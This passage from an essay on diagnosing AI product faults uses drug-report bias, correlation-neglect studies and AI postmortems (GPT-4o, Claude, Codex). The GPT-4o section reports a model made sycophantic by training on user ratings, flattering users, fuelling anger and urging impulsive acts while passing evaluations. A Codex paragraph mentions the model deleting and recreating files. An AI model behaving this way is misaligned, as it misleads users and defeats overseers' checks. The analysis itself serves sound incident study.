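MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to a nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects watch for them and blame the medicine for ordinary symptoms. Pharmac and the medicines regulator maintained that the two versions were pharmaceutically identical. But the number of reports does not show how many patients developed or misread symptoms after the broadcasts, and how many had felt unwell for months and now learned that they could report it. The second group would be like the 50 true complaints above.

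The researchers compared three symptoms named in the television items with three that were not, to see whether the broadcasts had influenced reports. The table gives the average number of reports per month.

| Symptom | Named on television? | Before any coverage | After the television coverage began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Yes | 0.4 | 24 |
| Foggy brain | Yes | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Brain zaps | Yes | 0 | 7 |
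| Dizziness | No | 0.2 | 7 |
| Irritability | No | 0.2 | 4.75 |
| Drug withdrawal syndrome | No | 0.4 | 4.25 |

Reports of the symptoms named on air generally rose more, but the baselines are tiny (0.4 a month is two reports in five months), and only reports of suicidal thoughts rose significantly in both statistical tests. Reports of symptoms that nobody mentioned on air also became far more common. A company that used complaints about other features as its baseline after a viral post would therefore probably remove only part of the post's effect.

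The effect of publicity on reporting varies widely. Reports about a thyroid medicine in New Zealand rose by 1,866% after the first television story about it. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, somewhat more than doubled after the problem drew attention in 2001. When regulators warned that a class of asthma drugs could affect mood, mental health contacts among adults rose from 8.32% to 8.93% a month, though suicide attempts among people aged 18 to 29 rose from 0.06% to 0.09%. Contacting a health service takes more effort than filling in a form, which may be why contacts rose so little.

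Sometimes nobody can tell how much of a rise in reports publicity caused. *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* described a jump in hair-loss reports for the drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide around the time the American regulator flagged the problem, and could not rule out an effect of media attention. Growing use of the drugs would also have raised the count.

Statistical screening does not remove reporting bias. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* cites work by Ghosh and Dewanji showing that this bias can affect two well-known methods of searching the databases for suspicious pairs of drugs and reactions. A count that does not depend on anyone deciding to report helps more. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* compared spontaneous reports with a study that followed patients in hospital emergency departments.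 It found that the spontaneous reports often concerned drugs that were new or in the news. The coding company could similarly measure the share of cut-off replies in a random sample of sessions.

Duplicate reports are a separate problem. One patient's reaction may reach a database from the patient, the doctor and the manufacturer, and one user may send a company the same complaint by email and through the app. Record matching finds such pairs by estimating how probable their similarities would be if the two reports were unrelated. Suppose two complaints share a software version, an hour and an error message, and that unrelated complaints match on these with probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1. If the matches are independent, one unrelated pair in a thousand matches on all three. If duplicates always match, the likelihood ratio in favour of a duplicate is 1,000. But a hundred complaints form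 4,950 pairs. If five of those are duplicates, the prior odds are about 1 to 1,000, so the matching pair has only about an even chance of being a duplicate.

Publicity makes duplicate complaints harder to identify, because different users who have read the same post may describe their trouble in the same words and at the same time. An account number or the identifier of the failed request is more useful for finding duplicates, since users could not have copied it from a post.

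### Do people discount what they hear twice?

Even people who know that several messages share a source may fail to adjust for it. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants, mostly students in Bonn, to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C and A with D. Both groups therefore had the same information, and the instructions explained how the averages worked.

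In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging these numbers gives about 9.9, because A's estimate then gets 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

In nine of the ten rounds, the groups' guesses differed significantly in the direction of double counting. On a scale where 0 means no double counting and 1 means averaging the messages at face value, Enke and Zimmermann report medians of 0.05 for the first group and 0.68 for the second. Most people in the second group scored close to either 0 or 1. Double counting pulls guesses too far towards whatever A reported, which can make them too high or too low. In the round above, the true number was 10, so the double counters' guesses were closer by luck.

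Tripling the payment made participants work longer but did not reduce the error. The error disappeared when there were only two computers and one average, but came back when participants received more messages, even though the arithmetic was the same. Showing people both arrangements and telling them to watch which one applied reduced the average score by 0.25. So the main obstacle seems to be noticing the overlap, and a complaints team would probably gain more from a "links to the same post" label than from a lesson in statistics.

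Everyday testimony usually has no correct answer, unlike the arithmetic in those experiments. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) used invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Every participant read one unfavourable article. Some also read four favourable articles citing four different experts, some read four citing the same expert, and some read only one favourable article. Compared with a single favourable article, four experts raised agreement by 15 points on a 100-point scale, and one expert cited four times raised it by 13. The 2-point difference was not significant.

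The result was the same when the articles were replaced with student essays on a Swedish tax, and when participants had to identify the sources before giving their opinion. In another experiment, half the participants said beforehand that separate sources would be more believable. In this group, agreement rose by 20 points with four experts and by 14 points with one expert repeated, but the group was too small to show whether the difference was real.

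The effect mostly disappeared in a fifth experiment, about whether students had seen a bear at a high school. Separate witnesses raised agreement by 23 points, while four articles about a single witness raised it by only 4. Some user complaints, such as "My reply stopped halfway through a function", resemble a bear sighting, while others, such as "the assistant has got worse", resemble a forecast about the economy. If the experiments carry over to complaints, a team is more likely to overcount the vague ones.

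The participants were not obviously wrong about the economy. Several journalists may choose the same economist because she is unusually good, and four economists may all have used the same official figures. Yousif and colleagues acknowledge that readers could have assumed journalists select sources in this way. *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2021) tested a related explanation in three experiments and found the illusion when it was unclear whether the original sources were independent. UNSW's summary, *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), adds that information about how the original sources used evidence can reduce the illusion.

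Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *The Illusion of Consensus*, lists one attempt, a student project, which failed. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten supporting posts about genetically modified crops. The first few posts raised confidence about equally whether they cited one expert or several. After that, confidence kept rising only when the experts were different. The paper also cites a study by Alister and colleagues in which people favoured independent sources slightly on average, but only 23% did so consistently.

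People therefore seem to discount repetition once there is a lot of it, but that is little help to a company that decides after the first few complaints. If the company has a language model summarise the complaints instead, it could test the model with Enke and Zimmermann's task. A model that allows for the overlap should give the same estimate from the four original numbers as from A's number and the three averages.

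### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Publicity produced too many complaints in the cases so far, but some faults produce too few because they please the people they affect. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users have little reason to complain when the model has just endorsed their anger.

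Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, a set of internal benchmarks, gave generally good results. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model and the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI weighed these objections against the positive results and released the update.

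The two sets of good results were weak evidence for different reasons. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, so a sycophantic model could do as well on them as a better-behaved one. In the A/B tests, OpenAI judged the model partly by the same kind of user rating that it had used to train it. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

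A measure that helped train a model cannot be an independent check on the effects of that training. If training on ratings raises approval as reliably by making a model more flattering as by making it more useful, higher approval is not evidence of which one happened, however many users take part in the test. The A/B tests may have been somewhat more informative, since ratings were only one of several rewards and the tests also measured usage.

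OpenAI said in an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. By the Sunday after the release, it had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

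The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. With hindsight that seems right, and OpenAI has since said that it will block releases on qualitative grounds even when the metrics look good. How much weight the testers deserved at the time depends on how often testers feel that something is off about an update that turns out to be fine, a figure that neither account gives. If they feel it about one good update in three, and about every bad one, their unease has a likelihood ratio of only 3. That would still be stronger evidence than the ratings could provide, and probably enough to justify a few days of tests aimed at whatever was bothering them.

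### Which complaints deserve more weight?

Complaints made before any publicity are the most useful for judging whether a fault exists, because no widely read post could have prompted them. The company should therefore record when the first such post appeared and count the complaints before and after it separately. Ten early complaints from unconnected users may be stronger evidence than a thousand later ones, but they would be weaker evidence if they all came from the same office, where one bad network could explain them all.

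A late complaint can still be strong evidence if it contains a detail the user could not have got from the post. Suppose the faulty software always breaks off just after a table, and the post did not mention this. If 30% of users who have the fault describe this detail, and only 1% of those repeating the post would invent it, the detail has a likelihood ratio of 30. The company can also check the user's session for the fault, and then her reason for complaining no longer matters.

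Reproducing the problem has the same advantage, but failing to reproduce it may mean little. If a fault cuts off 2% of replies at random, an engineer who tries twenty times has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Finally, complaints may come mainly from one version or platform. Suppose 30% of users have a new version of the assistant and send 60% of the complaints. Per user, they complain 3.5 times as often as the others. A post that makes everyone twice as likely to complain doubles both rates and leaves the ratio at 3.5, so such publicity cannot explain the difference. But the difference could arise without a fault in the new version if the post named that version, or if people who install updates early also complain more readily. The company can check the second possibility by looking at complaints about something the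 update did not change, such as billing. If users of the new version also complain about billing 3.5 times as often as the others, the new version is probably not the cause.

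## How can investigators find out whether signals share a cause?

Investigators can test a suspected cause without changing the software by comparing billing complaints. Some other tests are even easier, while the most demanding ones require withdrawing a new release from customers. The company should start with the easy tests, because they may be enough to confirm or rule out the cause, and will at least reduce the number of changes it has to undo later.

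### Tracing and dating the signals

As a first test, an engineer writes down, for each signal, which raw data it came from, which software processed the data, who or what judged the data, and why anyone looked. This takes perhaps an hour. In the running example, the benchmark, the log monitor and the model grader all used stored copies as raw data, so she checks the copies first. If two signals have no entry in common, they are less likely to share a source of error, though they could still share one she didn't think to write down.

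She can also check whether the signals concern the same replies. Suppose that, out of 1,000 benchmark replies, the scoring program newly marks 40 as wrong and the log monitor flags 20 as broken. If the two signals were unrelated, about one reply would be on both lists. If 18 are on both, the signals almost certainly share a cause. That cause could be a bug that cuts off replies or damage to the stored copies. She has to look at what users received to find out which.

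Next, she compares when each signal began with the company's log of changes. A match is stronger evidence when the company makes changes less often. Suppose the first broken replies appear within an hour after a change. If the company makes 20 changes a week, the hours after them cover at most 12% of the week, so an unrelated problem would seldom start in one of them. If the effects of a bad change always appear within an hour, the match favours a change as the cause by a likelihood ratio of about 8. With 200 changes a week at random times, about 70% of all moments fall within an hour after a change, and the ratio is only 1.4.

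A mismatch in timing can be more decisive, since a change cannot have caused signals that began before it. But the engineer has to know when the signals began. A weekly benchmark can only date a drop to within a week, and complaints arrive some time after the trouble starts.

The earliest oddity is not always the cause either. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) had a language-model agent diagnose recorded failures in large software systems, and they instructed it to prefer the candidate that appeared first. When they deleted that one instruction, the agent solved eight more cases overall, though they do not claim the difference is statistically reliable.

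### Comparing groups

A fault that affects only part of a service leaves a pattern in where signals appear. The table shows where they should appear under five possible explanations of the coding assistant's problems.

| Possible cause | Where the signals should appear |
|---|---|
| Serving bug on some servers | On those servers, with the old model and the new one |
| Training change | Wherever the new model runs, on every server |
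| Bug in the new version of the app | Among users of that version, whichever server they reach |
| Damaged stored copies | In the copies but not on users' screens |
| Viral post | In complaints from every group, but not in the logs |

If the complaints and the cut-off replies come mainly from the same servers, a common cause on those servers is more likely. If the complaints come mainly from one app version and the cut-off replies from one group of servers, there are probably two causes.

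Groups often overlap. If most users of the new app also reach the new servers, both comparisons will show a difference, and the engineer has to compare app versions within each group of servers. She should also count how many comparisons she makes. If she makes twenty, about one will be significant at the 5% level by chance alone, so she needs a correction such as Bonferroni.

Splitting the data shows where a fault is most visible, but the fault may extend further. *The Goblin Incident* (2026), a blog post about an OpenAI post-mortem, describes models that had begun to mention goblins far too often. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of traffic but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times the rate in the rest of the traffic. But mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion in samples generated without the Nerdy prompt, so withdrawing the personality would not have removed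 the fault from the model.

### Signals that should not move

The engineer can also look for a signal that a rival cause would change but the suspected fault would not. Suppose she cannot tell whether the new model has become worse or the harness that tests it has broken. She runs the unaltered old model through the same harness. If a broken harness lowers the old model's score 90% of the time, and a working harness gives a lower score by chance 10% of the time, an unchanged score favours a fault in the new model by a likelihood ratio of 9, and a lower score favours a broken harness by the same ratio.

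A control cannot help investigators choose between two explanations if it would be the same under both, as the number of visits to the company's website would be. A control can also respond to the cause it is meant to exclude. After the television coverage of venlafaxine, for example, reports increased even for symptoms that the coverage had not mentioned.

### Holding the suspected cause fixed

Reichenbach's screening off also provides a test: once the suspected cause is held fixed, the signals should no longer be correlated.

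Suppose the engineer suspects a setting that speeds up replies. She has records of 1,000 server-days (one server running for one day), and the setting was on for 100 of them. The records show whether a test request failed that day and whether complaints from the server's users were unusually high. Each happened on 80% of server-days with the setting on and 10% with it off. Both happened on 73 server-days, compared with about 29 expected if they were unrelated.

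She then separates the server-days by whether the setting was on. If the setting accounts for the whole correlation, both signals should appear on about 64 of the 100 server-days with it on and about 9 of the 900 with it off. If they appear together on 40 of the 900, something else is linking them.

Poor records can make this test fail even when the suspicion is correct. Suppose the log has the wrong setting for 5% of server-days. Of the 140 server-days it lists with the setting on, 45 really had it off. Both signals appear on 61 of the 140, compared with the 46 expected if they were independent. The engineer might look for a second fault to explain the difference, when errors in her log caused it.

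### When the cause is hidden

Now suppose the servers turn on this setting automatically whenever they are overloaded, but nobody recorded the load. The overload makes test requests fail and users complain, and the setting does no harm.

The engineer's records look the same as before. The signals begin when the setting comes on, they appear on the servers that have it, and their correlation disappears once she holds the setting fixed. Both explanations predict every count equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and more records of the same kind would not change it. Records could distinguish the explanations only if the setting and the overload sometimes occurred separately and someone had recorded both.

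She can tell the two explanations apart by turning the setting off on some overloaded servers chosen at random. Test requests should then fail on about one server-day in ten if the setting caused the failures, and on eight in ten if the overload did.

The choice of which records to examine can also create a misleading pattern. Suppose benchmark drops and bursts of complaints are unrelated, each occurs in one week in ten, and the company investigates only when at least one of them occurs. In its investigation files, every week without a burst of complaints has a benchmark drop, but only one in ten of the weeks with a burst does. The two signals seem to exclude each other because either one is enough to start an investigation. The pattern disappears when the company also counts the weeks with neither signal.

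### Undoing one change at a time

Investigators can use a rollback, which undoes one change, to see which signals disappear. Suppose a company released changes A and B shortly before the trouble began. It undoes one, restores it, and then undoes the other.

| Signals after undoing A only | Signals after undoing B only | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disappear | Remain | A is responsible |
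| Remain | Disappear | B is responsible |
| Disappear | Disappear | A and B do harm only in combination |
| Remain | Remain | Either is enough alone, or the cause is elsewhere |

In the last case, the company has to undo both changes together. If the signals then disappear, either change was enough by itself.

Bursts of complaints often fade on their own, so if complaints stop after a rollback, that is only weak evidence that the change caused them, unless the company keeps the change in place for some users as a comparison. The company also needs enough observations after each step. If a fault cuts off 2% of replies, for example, it needs to see about 150 replies in a row without a cutoff before concluding that the fault is probably gone.

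Testing sixty changes separately could take sixty rollbacks. If exactly one change is responsible, and it does harm regardless of the others, the company can find it in about six rollbacks by undoing half the remaining candidates each time. Undoing all sixty at once would help customers soonest but would not identify the harmful change. During a serious failure that is probably still the right choice, since the company can look for the harmful change afterwards on test servers.

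### Three bugs at Anthropic, August to September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), these complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation. By late August they were more frequent and persistent, and the company investigated. It found three separate bugs in the software and servers that run the models.

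| Bug | Began | Models affected | What went wrong | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, errors in code | Rolled back 2 September |
| Compiler | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | Rolled back 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

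The routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load balancing change.

Even with that connection, investigators could easily have misread the dates. The load-balancing change explains why complaints rose on the 29th, but the bug had begun 24 days earlier. If Anthropic had only undone the change, complaints would probably have dropped, but a small share of requests would still have gone to the wrong servers.

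Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage, partly, the company says, because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. The damage would also have been hard to see because most requests were routed correctly. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 questions, with a normal score of 80%, had passed through the same routing as customers' requests, and that misrouted questions were answered correctly only 60% of the time. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the score would drop by 0.16 points. Even at 16%, it would drop by only 3.2 points, or about 2.4 standard errors if the questions were independent. Comparing the 160 misrouted questions with the other 840 would show a gap of 20 points between the two types of server, or nearly five standard errors.

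Users gave contradictory accounts because the bug affected them unequally. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so one person could get bad replies all afternoon while a colleague got none. Ten bad replies in one session were therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

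The bugs also affected platforms differently, which added to the confusion. Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon and Google, and the second and third bugs did not affect those services. The routing bug did, but it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic says that the mixture of symptoms and rates looked like random, inconsistent degradation. No single bug explained all the reports, so an investigator who assumed one fault would have found evidence against every candidate. There was also less reason than usual to prefer a single-fault explanation, because Anthropic had made several changes within five days.

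Rolling back a change can stop errors without revealing their underlying cause, as the compiler bug shows. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 after finding that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token (a word or part of a word). In late August, it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. Undoing the August change stopped the errors by restoring the workaround, but the older bug remained. Anthropic later switched to an exact method.

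This bug was also hard to observe because its behaviour changed with factors such as whether debugging tools were running. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often could not trace a vague complaint back to the reply that prompted it.

Anthropic first saw the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model. It later noticed user reports about Opus 3 that matched the bug, and rolled back the change for that model eight days after the first rollback. Such a match is useful evidence but weaker than a successful prediction, because someone who knows what a bug does can usually find a few complaints that resemble it. The postmortem does not report whether the Opus 3 complaints stopped afterwards. For Sonnet 4, the engineers could not reproduce the bug but undid the change as a precaution. The other two bugs had also affected Sonnet 4, so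 even if complaints had stopped, that could not have shown whether the compiler bug had contributed.

### The Codex investigation of October 2025

OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent, Codex, had a less clear result. Users had increasingly reported worse performance from around 15 September 2025, when the company launched a new model, GPT-5-Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written with the Codex team, says that the team had seen no immediate problem in its own use or its main product metrics. OpenAI still assigned a group of engineers to spend a week thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one.

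The date alone was not enough to identify the cause. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists two relevant changes under 15 September, the new model and automatic compaction, in which Codex summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Either could have made long sessions worse.

To trace the complaints, OpenAI changed Codex's feedback command so that engineers could follow a reported conversation to the exact hardware that processed it. They were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. All OpenAI employees switched to the setup customers used, which made their own experience more relevant as evidence.

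The team also removed over 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and began removing 80 more. Sixty switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, so removing them left far fewer possible explanations. But if the complaints had stopped after the removal, nobody would have known which flag was responsible.

The team trained statistical models of how hourly user retention (whether people keep using the product) varied with features of their requests, such as the Codex version, operating system, time of day, hardware and type of subscription. The engineers also ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, and the retention data gave this some support. This agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar benchmarks would be, because retention may reflect who uses which machine, while the evaluations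 gave every machine the same tasks.

OpenAI took the old hardware out of service. It also found that performance fell with each compaction in a session, and that more sessions used compaction over time. A bug in how the software restricted the model's output explained reports of replies that switched language mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In some cases the model deleted and recreated files when an edit failed, or retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits.

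The engineers also reviewed over 100 changes to the software that passes requests to the model and found only two extra newline characters, which did not affect performance. Evaluations showed no harm from web search or from two months of changes to the prompts. Tibo concluded that there was no conclusive large problem, but a combination of several smaller faults and shifts in how people used Codex.

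That reading is reasonable, but it depends on what the tests could detect. The comparison of Codex versions began with version 0.40, but automatic compaction had been introduced in 0.36. A fault present in every version from 0.40 onwards would not have made any of them look worse than the others. The separate evaluation of compaction partly filled this gap.

### A cause found three months later

In January 2026, an outside developer reported another fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traced it to a security measure that removed certain environment variables, settings that tell programs where to find the libraries they need. Programs started by Codex could then fail to find fast mathematical libraries or use the graphics processor, and they fell back on slower methods without an error message. In Fitch's test, one calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239, about 11 times as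 long. He puts the slowdown for some graphics-processor work at 100 to 300 times.

OpenAI accepted the diagnosis. In the message accompanying its fix, it cites Fitch's GitHub issue and an earlier one, and says that losing these variables can cause significant performance problems. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, it credits Fitch and says the fault had caused slowdowns of ten times or more. Neither text confirms the figure of 300 or connects the fault with the complaints of the previous autumn.

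Fitch presents the fault as the root cause that OpenAI's investigators had missed, but by his own timeline it cannot have started the complaints. The first affected version, 0.43, came out on 1 October, about two weeks after they began. The fault may well explain some of the later reports that Codex was slow. Fitch also says that the investigation went on for weeks, whereas Tibo describes it as taking about one week.

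The investigators had compared versions from before and after the change and found equal performance. This is consistent with Fitch's account, because the fault affected only users whose programs relied on those variables. An evaluation without such a program would have missed it in every version. Fitch also points out that the security measure ran before profilers and logging had started. He used a simple test, printing the variables inside and outside Codex and comparing them.

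### What automated diagnosis can do

Language-model agents can now run many of these tests themselves, with mixed results. OpenRCA is a benchmark of 335 real software failures with 68 gigabytes of logs and other records. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the best model in the original OpenRCA study solved about 11% of the cases, even with a specialised agent.

Later systems have done better, mostly when they were told how the particular software tends to fail. Gopal and Krishnan report that RCAFlow, a 2026 system, solved between 34% and 47% of cases on OpenRCA's three datasets, but only 10% to 16% without its knowledge base. Their own agent, built on GPT-5.2, solved 14.1% of cases in a held-out part of the benchmark. Rules that another agent had extracted from failures with known causes raised this to 35.9%. Rules written without looking at any failures, from the fault names and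 a list of the available measurements, raised it only to 19.2%. A company that wants automated diagnosis should therefore keep good records of what caused its past incidents.

Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA*, launched in May 2026, tests a similar skill on Kubernetes, software that runs services across many machines. The leading models scored below 50%. Newer models may do better, but a leaderboard may not identify the best tool for a given company. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) compares results on 11 subsystems from three benchmark families and warns against treating the overall winner as a recommendation for any one subsystem.

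Gopal and Krishnan used part of OpenRCA to test four algorithms that try to infer causes from correlations alone. All four were less accurate than simply picking the components with the largest anomalies. Each failure window has only about 30 readings per measurement, taken one minute apart, so a cause and its effect a few seconds later look simultaneous.

A correct answer may also rest on poor evidence. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the relevant evidence in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on another. Agents often stopped at a log message that described the symptom and never checked the faulty part that caused it. *DataTrace* (2026) notes that a large share of the correct answers on OpenRCA's successor were also not grounded in the evidence. If two agents name the same cause after reading the same suggestive log line, their agreement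 adds little evidence beyond that line.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell et al., 2026) catalogues 16 common reasoning failures from a study of six models. Some of these failures predict whether the final diagnosis will be right, so an engineer should read an agent's reasoning as well as its conclusion.

### When is the investigation finished?

Human investigators can also stop too early, especially after finding a real fault. In the earlier example of explaining away, finding a bad training change returned the probability of a serving bug to its usual 10%. That is well above the 1% threshold for investigating, so the company should keep looking.

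The company can check whether a known fault fully explains the signals by calculating how strong each signal should be if there is no other fault. Suppose it normally gets 50 complaints a week, and it finds a bug that should have added another 50, but it received 160. A count expected to be 100 would normally vary by about 10 by chance, so the 60 extra complaints need another explanation.

The servers and dates of the leftover reports may help identify their cause. If they match those of the bug, the bug probably affected more users than the company thought, or those users were more willing to report it. If the reports come from other servers, or began before the bug did, another cause is more likely. If the surplus begins when a widely read post appears, it may only reflect publicity. The Opus 3 reports were leftovers in a sense, because Anthropic had not yet undone the compiler change on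 that model.

Repairing the bug is a second test. If complaints return to 50 a week, a second fault that adds 10 a week could still be present, because a weekly count of 50 normally varies by about 7. Over four weeks, such a fault would add 40 complaints to an expected 200, nearly three times the normal variation of 14. The company could detect that with reasonable confidence, provided nothing else had changed how often users complain.

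The total number of complaints can look normal while a few people have serious trouble. A fault like Fitch's could slow some users' work a hundredfold and add only a handful of complaints to thousands. The company should also examine the most severe unexplained cases individually, especially those that share an unusual setup.

The Codex team never published such an accounting. Tibo's report gives the share of sessions affected for only one of its causes, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the small faults together explain the complaints. Current benchmarks give little guidance on when to stop looking for causes, because they can give away the number in advance. Gopal and Krishnan's agent, for example, was told whether each failure had one cause or two.

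## What were the benchmark drop, the complaints and the logs worth in the Claude Code case of 2026?

In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Code saw much the same signals as the invented company: growing complaints, an analysis of logs and a drop on a benchmark. Anthropic later traced the complaints to three changes in its own software, much as it had found three bugs in 2025. It published the dates of the changes, so outsiders can check which signals each change could have caused.

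### What users saw

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems.

On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, filed a public bug report saying that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* describes the underlying analysis of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. The assistant made 6.6 file reads for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The bug report drew more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments within days.

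The analysis had linked the decline to an update that hid the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on 6 April that the update changed only what users saw, and that the missing text was "likely influencing the analysis". He also named two changes that did affect reasoning. Since 9 February, a feature called adaptive thinking had let the model decide how long to reason, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting to medium.

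On 12 April, BridgeMind, the team behind the coding benchmark BridgeBench, said that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", or deliberately weakened. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy on a test for made-up statements had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week. By then, users on X, GitHub and Reddit had spent weeks sharing anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed, according to *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026).

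Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April.

| Change | In force | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less reasoning, unless the user changed the setting |
| Bug in clearing old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | After an hour's pause, a session lost its earlier reasoning on every turn |
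| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. They did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models directly.

### The complaints

The users who complained were right that something was wrong, but the number of complaints was a poor measure of how much. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude had recently gained a large number of new users, which would have increased complaints anyway. After 2 April, many people had also read Laurenzo's bug report. They could react to it in a second without checking their own sessions, so its 2,200 reactions added little evidence to the report.

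Even some of the March complaints may have come from users who started looking for mistakes after reading about the lower effort setting, which Anthropic had announced in a dialog inside the product. The dialog cannot have influenced people who missed it. One user replied to bcherny that he learned of the new default only after the quality of the output had nosedived. He said he then set effort to the maximum and had not had a terrible session since. He is only one person, but his account is better evidence about the effort setting than a hundred complaints that Claude "feels dumber".

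Details like this also help separate the causes. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft whom Nolan quotes, had set effort to the maximum and still found that the assistant ignored instructions and repeated mistakes, so the lower default cannot explain his trouble. The reasoning bug could, since it made the assistant forgetful and repetitive and was active for most of the two weeks he described. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults.

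Anthropic's own checks were much less useful. The change that contained the reasoning bug had passed code reviews by people and by software, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by employees. But the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A test without such a pause will pass whether or not the bug is there, so passing it has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does passing any number of similar tests. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on the company's internal servers, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when employees tested the public version.

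Cherny's assurances have a similar limit. According to vibecodehq, a user asked him whether he knew of any other internal changes that could have caused the decline, and he said he did not. He would have given the same honest answer if there was a bug that nobody had yet connected with the complaints.

### One set of logs, many measures

Laurenzo's case looked strong partly because many measures worsened together. The share of edits made to files the assistant had not recently read rose from 6.2% in the first period to 33.7% in mid-March. Visible self-corrections rose from 8.2 to 21.0 per 1,000 tool calls, and user interruptions from 0.9 to 5.9.

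However, these measures all came from one engineering group's sessions on four projects, and Claude itself did the analysis. Reads per edit and edits without a recent read also count many of the same actions. If the group had moved to a different kind of work, all the measures could have shifted together. If such a shift had a one-in-ten chance of happening over two months without any fault in the assistant, the joint likelihood ratio of all the measures could be at most 10.

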